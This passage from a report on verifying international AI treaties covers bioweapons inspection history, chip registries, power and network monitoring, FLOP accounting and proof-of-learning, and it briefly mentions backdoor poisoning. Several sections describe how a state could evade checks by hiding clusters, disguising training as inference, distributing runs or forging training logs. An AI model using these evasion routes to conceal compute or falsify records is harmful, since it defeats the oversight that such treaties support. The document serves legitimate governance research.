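At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine. They also tried to keep the visitors away from a chamber built for explosions. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said the milling machines inside sealed enclosures were for grinding salt and the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects.

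Each of these things might have had an innocent explanation, although salt doesn't normally need that much containment. The visitors became far more suspicious when they saw them all together and heard the explanations change. But they couldn't examine documents, and the hosts objected to sampling, so they left with only their own observations and a series of denials.

The Soviet Union asked for return visits and sent a team to four American sites that December. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the team saw derelict lines for filling weapons. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but the visitors claimed that it had mothballed the equipment. On a later visit to a plant in Indiana, Russian inspectors found the remains of another weapons factory, which Kelly says clearly dated from the 1940s. Age is useful evidence because it is hard to make new equipment look as if it has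 decayed for fifty years.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at 24 hours' notice. American and British teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At three of them they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in buildings hardened against attack and rooms designed for filling weapons. But Russia defined a site by its legal owner, so the inspectors couldn't enter a suspicious building next door unless they gave up a visit elsewhere. The agreement's rules on managed access also restricted sampling and recording. Russia never let the inspectors into its military laboratories, and the process petered out in 1996.

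Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about these sites but didn't produce a "smoking gun". A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. The visits therefore helped most as a test of a defector's testimony. Without Pasechnik, the teams wouldn't have known which buildings to visit or which explanations to doubt, and even with his help they couldn't tell whether the programme had ended.

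Kelly thinks managed access failed because it needs a high level of cooperation. If a host covers one machine but is candid about everything else, the cover is probably little reason for suspicion. In Russia the inspectors already had reason to disbelieve their hosts, so each restriction made them more suspicious.

On the American side, the drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it let Russian inspectors in. Kelly says the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. AI companies may well react the same way to foreign inspectors.

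### Who does the inspecting

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They did the work during a two-day research event in April 2026.

| | Treaties between two parties | Treaties among many parties |
|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | 95% | – |
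| An international organisation inspects | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with satellites and similar monitoring | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against concealment | 7 | 0 |

The difference makes sense because two countries can easily arrange to inspect each other, but 100 countries doing the same would form 4,950 pairs. A neutral organisation is also harder to accuse of bias. The exact ratio is less reliable because the samples are small. The published percentages would fit 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 38 in the others, in which case 4.9% is only three mechanisms.

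Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The IAEA has more than 1,300 facilities to watch and can't keep thirty people at the gate of each. The researchers recommend that a future AI treaty also rely on remote monitoring. Its organisation would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

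They want an alarm to trigger some of these inspections automatically because, in their view, states rarely demand a challenge inspection of a violator with a powerful ally. This would avoid one political obstacle, but the alarm would have to be accurate. If 1,300 data centres each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would have to make about 13 unnecessary visits a month. Governments would also fight over where to set the alarm's threshold.

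### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why AI is harder to inspect than the weapons in their database. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, whereas the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would soon be out of date. At that rate, it would have changed between six and 26 times during the 13 years that Americans could watch Votkinsk.

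Dual use matters for inspection, but sarin is an unusually easy case. Enriched uranium also has civilian uses, and inspectors handle that by measuring how much there is and where it goes. Fermenters and test chambers have civilian uses too, and in Russia inspectors failed to establish what people were doing with them. AI chips resemble both, because inspectors can count them, as they can weigh uranium, but can't see what they are computing. A treaty that limits how many chips a site has would therefore be much easier to verify than one that limits what the site does with them.

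Three other differences matter at least as much. A missile has to leave the factory on a railcar, but a trained model can leave through a cable or on a portable drive, so guarding the gate would achieve very little. Enriching uranium leaves tails and dust that inspectors can test decades later. A training run leaves no such residue on the chips, so once the owner has deleted the files, inspectors have to look for indirect traces such as electricity bills. The inspectors in South Africa could accept that the weapons records were gone because they had accounted for the uranium. With AI, the dangerous product is a file, and accounting for every chip wouldn't show that nobody had kept a copy.

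Defectors could be as useful as they were in Iraq and Russia, because a large training project needs many skilled people and some of them may be willing to talk. But inspectors would still need logs or machines to check what a defector told them.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two countries whose AI programmes matter most, have barely begun to discuss verification. Their officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

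Talks resumed in 2026. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange set for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

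Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control.

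None of these understandings, as the two governments have described them, includes any means of verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military promise will work. Compliance with that promise would be extremely hard to inspect. An inspector might see an officer at a console with a button, but couldn't tell whether the software needed him to press it or whether he ever rejected its recommendations.

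The incident channel depends on each government reporting honestly. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Each government could partly check some of the other's reports. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer in the other, the victim has logs of the attack and will notice if no warning comes. But if an accident stays inside a Chinese or American laboratory, the other country has no evidence of its own to compare with a report.

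A verified agreement doesn't look close. In the same VOA report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that September's limited results may be nearly the most that US-China relations allow. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

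## Counting chips and accounting for computing time

An inspector can find out how much computing power a party has by counting its AI chips. She needs measurements and records to find out what the chips did, and these always leave a margin of error that could hide a small training run.

### Counting the chips at a declared site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to count chips that needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.

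1. Owners declare every data centre that holds AI chips. They enter each chip in a registry with its owner and location, and update the entry when they sell or move it.
2. Inspectors visit the site, pick chips at random from the registry and look for them by serial number.
3. Between visits, cameras film the racks, and inspectors monitor whatever goes in and out of the building.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests the IAEA's seals as a model. Each seal has its own number and is visibly damaged if someone opens it. A seal across a server's case would show an inspector whether anyone had removed a chip since her last visit.

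Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips in a registry and has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 59 chips at random from the registry and looks for them has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if the company has kept all its declared chips in place and brought in 5,000 undeclared ones, she will find every chip she looks for. To detect the undeclared chips, she should also pick racks from the floor plan and check that every chip in them is in the registry.

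The extra chips could also be in a room that isn't on the plan. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants, sometimes during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. A company with two sites could also get chips counted twice by moving them from one site to the other overnight. Seals or visits to both sites on the same day would make this difficult.

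The inspector should also have some of the chips run a test problem, since an empty case with the right serial number could be counted as a chip.

Scher and Thiergart recommend moving chips into a few data centres, which would make it easier to count them and account for their computing time. People and companies could still own chips and use them remotely, but whoever controlled those data centres would gain a great deal of power over everyone else's computing.

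### Power and heat

According to Scher and Thiergart, a data centre with 5,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, needs about 6 megawatts of electricity. A site with 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts, so a verifier can use a meter on the supply to estimate the maximum number of chips working at once. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could also convert the energy used into a rough number of FLOP, but that this might reveal only large violations. Adding 5,000 chips to the larger site would raise its electricity use by only 5%, and normal changes in workload can easily have a bigger effect.

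A company could avoid the electricity meter by running extra chips on its own generator. But nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Removing 6 megawatts of heat takes about 143 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. A verifier can therefore calculate the heat removed from the flow and temperature in the cooling pipes and compare it with the electricity meter's reading.

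Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work that sensors might reveal: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than that work requires, or the detailed pattern of their power use doesn't fit it. Putting a sensor on every chip would give the most precise readings, but a treaty might then require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

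### Two estimates that should agree

A verifier can estimate the size of a training run from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words it is trained on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

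The verifier can also estimate the size of the run from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the maximum number of calculations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ FLOP. The company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the training run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the company says the run took about 29 days, the two estimates agree.

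If the company says the run took 58 days, that implies utilisation of only 20%. It may have had many breakdowns, or half the cluster may have been doing something else.

A smaller discrepancy is much harder to interpret. If the company could achieve 40% utilisation but claims 38% was its best, it can use the difference, a twentieth of the cluster's work, for something else. To notice this, the verifier has to know the best achievable utilisation to within two percentage points. Baker and colleagues list estimating this maximum as an unsolved problem.

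The table shows how long a secret run would take on a hidden part of this cluster.

| Hidden share | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (10,000 chips) | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5% (5,000 chips) | 579 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| 1% (1,000 chips) | 2,894 days | 289 days | 29 days |

If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier who can account for 95% of the cluster's work has more than a year and a half to detect a secret run, because the company can use only the remaining 5% for it. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the company can finish a banned run in two months, and the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the cluster's work to rule one out over a whole year.

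These figures are for a single site. A state with ten such clusters could hide 5% of each, connect the hidden parts and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained computing across all of a party's sites instead of approving each one separately.

### When the simple formula misleads

The formula that multiplies parameters by tokens by 6 assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many large models don't. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for any one token, training it on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who used the total number of parameters would get a figure twenty times too high.

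A company close to a limit has a reason to understate how many parameters its model uses per token. The verifier can check the number by examining the model's design, but the company will want to keep the design secret. The estimate from chips and time is useful here because it doesn't depend on the design.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. The model writes many attempts at a task, and the company then trains it on some or all of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the model writes ten tokens for each one it learns from, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token learned, more than four times the six that the formula gives.

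Scher and Thiergart consider a similar possibility, that most of the computing behind a future model could go into generating its training text. A treaty would need to state whether such work counts towards a run's total. Otherwise a company could do most of the work on chips that it says are only running a finished model.

Inference, which means running a finished model for users, can take up most of a cluster. Suppose the company says its model of 500 billion parameters handles a trillion tokens a day for customers. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 10²⁴ FLOP a day. At 20% utilisation, this workload keeps about 58,000 chips busy.

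If the true figure is 900 billion tokens, the exaggeration gives the company about 5,800 chips for secret work, slightly more than the hidden 5% in the table. The verifier could compare the claim with customers' bills and network traffic, or recompute a sample of the answers. But the company may itself be the main user, running thousands of its own AI agents around the clock, and no outside customer could confirm that use.

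Companies may also declare work that isn't AI. Baker and colleagues say it would be suspicious for a major AI company to claim that it had spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. The output of some other work is easy to check. Anyone can quickly verify the results of cryptocurrency mining, for example.

### Telling training from inference

It would help if a verifier could tell from outside whether chips were training a model or running one. Chips often behave differently in the two cases. Scher and Thiergart give illustrative utilisation figures of 40% for training and 20% for inference, a difference that would affect how much power the chips use. Researchers have trained software to recognise types of work from such signs with some success, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work.

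To fool the software, a state could slow its training to 20% utilisation. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined government could probably manage.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making cheating harder by letting inspectors see the code for a short time. An inspector watches the chips run an approved model and records their power use and network traffic. After that, she needs only outside measurements, which should keep matching her recording. A cheat would have to imitate that particular program instead of inference in general. Because the inspector will have seen some very valuable secrets, they suggest she might have to live on site for a while with limited contact with home. She would also have to repeat the process whenever the company introduced a substantially different kind of work.

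Network traffic is probably a better sign of training than power use. In large-scale training, each group of chips usually works on its own share of the data, and after every step the groups exchange their proposed changes to all the weights. Scher and Thiergart calculate that for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, each group of 128 chips has to send about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group that only answers questions in text needs to receive about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

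They therefore propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips. The chips in a pod could exchange data without a speed limit, but the pod's link to everything else would carry only 125 kilobytes a second in each direction. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras to monitor them, without seeing the code.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that someone cheating might reduce the traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second, by compressing the data and exchanging it less often. This is still about 100 times the limit, so training would be about 100 times slower. They also consider splitting one very deep model across 128 pods, so that each pod handles a few of its layers. Even with generous assumptions, this setup would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta did.

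Under this limit, loading Llama would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. A cheat could also use that connection to train a model across several pods. At Llama's speed, each pod could do about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours and then combine its results with the other pods' while the connection was open. This might work badly or not at all, since the pods in the experiments they cite exchanged results every 500 steps, but inspectors would still need to control what passed through. The limit might also rule out generating images and video, which take up much more data than text.

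Another option is chips that can run models but not train them. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of Scher and Thiergart's report, notes that the market for chips specialised for inference has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be poor at training, but a determined state might still train models on them, because their designers weren't trying to prevent it.

### Data centres that nobody declared

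All these methods depend on knowing where the chips are. To find a site that a state has left out of its declaration, other countries can start with what they can see from outside.

Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. A country can also look for unexplained electricity use, either in data from the grid or with its own sensors. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each method. A state hiding a data centre could put it underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea, or build it inside a power station, where nobody would notice the extra electricity use.

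A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would use 120 megawatts, and few buildings use that much. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites or power data would reliably find a site with 5,000 chips. It would use 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and each year chips need less electricity to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a state could also hide the chips in an ordinary data centre.

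Searching all 500 data centres would be slow. The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 28 years to visit each data centre once.

Even if a satellite finds the building, its photographs can't show what the chips inside are doing. Harack and colleagues think such methods can give one state a rough idea of another's investment in chips and power, but are of limited use for checking rules about computing. Photographs are probably most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

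### Following chips from the factory

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than twenty factories make the advanced chips used for AI. The newest chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the most chips a factory could make from the number of these machines it has or from its floor area.

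The verifier can then account for chips roughly as inspectors accounted for South Africa's uranium. The number that left the factories, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number in declared data centres. Any missing chips may be in a secret cluster.

Public estimates of chip production are much too vague for verification. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. That range spans half a million chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days. A verifier would need the manufacturers' records, and inspectors or cameras in the factories to check those records.

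Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If 5,000 chips out of 2 million have gone missing, the verifier has to trace about 1,200 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But chips also break, and their owners throw them away. If 1% of chips have been discarded this way, the same sample will include about 12 of them. Owners would therefore have to keep proof of destruction, perhaps the chip itself.

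Customs and bank records can help account for a country's chips. If a country suddenly imports far more AI chips than its declared sites need, that is a reason to ask where the extra ones are. A state might avoid such questions by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own.

The hardest chips to trace are the millions that manufacturers sold before any treaty existed. Scher and Thiergart wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking these chips centrally, and they recommended that governments start doing so immediately.

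### People who know about a secret site

Hundreds of people usually work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret project would also need builders, electricians and people to repair the servers.

If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. With 30 people, the chance is 26%. A government would keep the group small and choose people it trusted. Their decisions would not be independent if all of them were under surveillance. AI systems may also take over more of the work, which would leave fewer people who could report it.

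Rewards can encourage whistleblowing. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But money is of little use to someone who may go to prison, or worse, for revealing a state secret.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person. The employees could also see some of what their employer had declared. An engineer who knows that the third floor is full of chips could then tell the inspector that the declaration covers only two floors.

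Intelligence agencies can also look for informants or break into computers without the other state's permission. But they often can't reveal how they know something, so other countries may not believe them. If an informant gives the address of a hidden data centre, inspectors can go and look, as they did after Pasechnik described the Soviet laboratories.

### Training spread over many small clusters

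A state could also train one model on many small clusters connected over the internet instead of in a large data centre. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on different data. The clusters exchange their changes from time to time, and each then continues training from the average.

Less frequent exchanges need less network capacity, but the model may learn less well. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments with a method called DiLoCo. With a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging every 500 steps worked about as well as exchanging after every step. With 1.1 billion parameters, the result was slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. In a separate experiment, researchers compressed the data by a factor of about 117 without harming the result, but they were adjusting an existing model, not training a new one.

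These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and even the larger of the two DiLoCo models was hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so they don't prove that a state could train a leading model this way. But a state could accept some waste. Scher and Thiergart think that if splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites raised the cost by 30%, for example, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading a run out costs very little, and conclude that a treaty has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

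MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same task. This threshold is very low, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

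MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in this rule. Someone could secretly set up thousands of clusters, each just below the limit, and train a model across them. This would be illegal because the clusters were working together, but if inspectors found one, its owner could say it was an ordinary small cluster, which anyone may have. The cluster wouldn't necessarily break the limit on network speed either, because that limit, 25 gigabits a second, is over 200 times what Scher and Thiergart think a pod might need with compression and infrequent exchanges.

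To make this harder, MIRI added a memory limit. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This can lower the number of slower chips allowed in an unregistered cluster. If an older chip has a third of an H100's speed but the same amount of memory, the maximum falls from 48 chips to 16.

According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many clusters. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried. MIRI had not yet published the full study when it announced the change in April 2026, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though it is clearer that more clusters are harder to hide.

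MIRI thinks such a network would need tens of thousands of clusters and technicians to visit each one. If there were 20,000 clusters, each with a 0.1% chance of being discovered in a year, inspectors would find about 20 a year. A small cluster is legal by itself, so finding one would prove very little, but 20 running the same software would be hard to explain. MIRI also expects inspectors to look for network traffic between clusters, though the operator could disguise it.

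So the low limit could work, but in a country where universities, hospitals and small companies own clusters of this size, inspectors would have to deal with thousands of owners who have nothing to hide.

### How the main proposals compare

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two require chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

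Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

| Proposal | What it needs | What it claims | Main limitation |
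|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, ten methods | For five methods, only a state's own resources; for the rest, access or agreed rules for chips | The methods can cover one another's weaknesses | Mostly about training, not the use of finished models |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip tracking, inspectors and strong political support | Physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready | Most of the methods need years of research |
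| Baker and colleagues, six layers | New devices or secure chips for three layers; people for the other three | States could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways | Covers work that uses thousands of chips for months |
| Harack and colleagues | Special hardware in data centres, and a shared data centre that both sides have checked | Rules on computing in data centres could be verifiable after five years of serious effort | Such rules aren't verifiable today |

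The proposals disagree about how useful satellites are. Wasil and colleagues consider them a valuable starting point, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can hide a building. This is partly a disagreement about what treaties will cover, since satellites are more useful when the forbidden clusters are larger.

Baker and colleagues disagree more seriously with MIRI about scale. They would leave small clusters unchecked because checking them would be more intrusive and need more precise methods. MIRI wants to register any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Power readings that can account for 95% of a large cluster would not help enforce that threshold, since 16 chips are 0.016% of a cluster of 100,000. MIRI's rule would depend on registration, chip tracking and informants.

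Some of the six layers may also be less independent than they seem. If a state built a secret chip factory, its chips would appear in no registry and would have no security features that the verifier could trust. Chip tracing and built-in controls would both fail, and the verifier would depend on informants and intelligence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that building controls into chips first requires finding the factories.

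A treaty next year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, chip records and people willing to talk. These could probably detect a large secret cluster, but they would provide much weaker evidence about what a declared cluster was computing. Harack and colleagues' special hardware is meant to solve that problem.

### Do better algorithms make the limits obsolete?

A common objection to limits on computing is that they soon become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. The hidden 5% of the example cluster, which needs 579 days to train it now, would need 64 days in two years and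 about a week in four.

The price of a given level of chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If AI systems take over more of the research, algorithms may improve even faster.

One reply is to keep lowering the limit. This works for a while, but each reduction covers more computers and leaves less room for error in the accounting. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor gaming computers, which would be very expensive and a serious invasion of privacy.

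Another reply is that better algorithms also help those with the most chips. A small cluster may be able to train in 2028 what a large one could train in 2026, but by then the large one will be able to train a better model. So if a treaty is mainly about whoever is ahead, inspectors can keep monitoring the largest clusters. This doesn't help with abilities that are dangerous no matter who is ahead, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

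Baker and colleagues accept that no limit can hold forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced models so that governments can learn what those models can do and prepare defences before others catch up. If governments need longer, they could restrict chip manufacture, and perhaps also large experiments to find better algorithms. Baker and colleagues call this option costly. Limits on such experiments would also be hard to check, because a new algorithm is an idea and leaves inspectors very little to count.

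As the objection says, better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit, but a limit can still be worth having if it gives governments time they will use. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long. If algorithms continue to improve threefold each year, those improvements will cancel out the slowdown in about four years.

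## Checking that the declared training run is the one that took place

A verifier who has counted a company's chips still can't tell which model they were used to train. But training is a computation, so she can check it afterwards by repeating it. If she starts from the same weights and uses the same data and code, she should get almost the same result as the company did. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so researchers have proposed that she repeat only a few parts that she picks at random.

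### Commit first, recompute later

The method began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. Its use for treaties goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who wanted rival governments to be able to check each other's training runs. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer gives the verifier hashes of its code and settings, of the data in the order the model will see it, and of the random seeds. A seed is a number from which software generates its random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same seed always produces the same choices.
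2. During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and hands over its hash. The checkpoint has to include the running averages that the software uses to decide how far to move each weight, because nobody could resume the training exactly without them.
3. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next.
4. For each segment, the developer produces the first checkpoint, the data and the code. The verifier checks them against the hashes and repeats the training steps.
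5. She compares her result with the developer's next checkpoint.

The developer has to commit before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. *SciCheck* (2026) uses a random number to choose them, one that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, as Shavit says the IAEA does.

To enforce a limit on the size of runs, Shavit would also require every run to start from weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed. Otherwise, a company could report one long run as ten short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

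If the developer kept no checkpoints, the verifier would have to repeat the whole run, and small numerical differences might still prevent her from matching the final weights.

### What 59 segments can and can't reveal

Suppose the developer divided the 10²⁶ FLOP run, which used 100,000 chips for 29 days, into 1,000 segments of about 42 minutes each. Rerunning 59 of them would take about 6% of the original computing, or about 34 days on a cluster of 5,000 chips. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments, the verifier would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified segment.

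Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking. With 10,000 segments, rerunning 59 repeats only 0.6% of the training and is just as likely to find a 5% falsification. But the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. If each one takes 5 terabytes, that is 50 petabytes instead of 5. Under *SciCheck*, the developer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. This saves a lot of storage but destroys evidence that someone might want later.

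If only one of the 1,000 segments is false, 59 reruns have about a 6% chance of including it. The verifier would have to rerun 950 segments to have a 95% chance.

This matters because a short period of training can change a model a lot. Developers often finish with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples to change how the model behaves, and it may take less time than one segment. A developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points are enough. Random reruns are therefore good evidence about the size of a run and most of its data, but poor evidence that nobody made a small addition to the training.

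The verifier can improve her chances by always rerunning the last ten segments, which adds another 1%, and any segments in which the weights moved unusually far. She should also check that the model the company uses has the same hash as the final checkpoint. Otherwise the company could carry out both a forbidden run and an innocent one, and show her only the innocent one. The company could still fine-tune the model after she leaves, and a few chips may be enough for that. Shavit concedes that his system doesn't cover small-scale training.

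### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about model theft. If two companies claim to have trained the same model, only the one that did should have a log of the run. The log contains checkpoints, a list of the data used at each step, hashes of that data, and the settings. A verifier tests whether the starting weights look random, then reruns the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a forger who skipped some of the training would probably have to make large jumps between checkpoints. If the company started from an existing model, it needs a log for that model too. The paper argues that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model.

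This turned out to be wrong. Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a valid-looking log with much less computation than training takes, by adjusting data until it seemed to lead to the model they already had.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the method's inventors, tested these attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). One didn't work when they tried it, and another succeeded only if the verifier allowed unreasonably large differences between the log and the rerun. But they found other attacks that needed less computation and worked under a wider range of conditions. They blamed two features of the method. The verifier has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit, and a forger who knows the verifier's rule for choosing segments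 can steer the choice towards ones that won't expose the forgery. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without understanding much better how training works. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed resistance to forgery as a subject for future research.

The problem is harder under a treaty, because a state hiding a breach has the complete records of the real run, whereas a thief has only the finished model. The state may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training.

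### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme that makes forgery harder by leaving the developer little choice of seed. The developer hashes all the training data together with a random number and uses the result as the seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.

Suppose a developer trained on a forbidden manual and wants to replace it with a cookbook in the records. Changing even one letter of the data changes the seed, and with it the whole order of the data. The checkpoints would then fit the old order and not the new one. The developer also can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to commit to the data before it knows the weights at each point in training.

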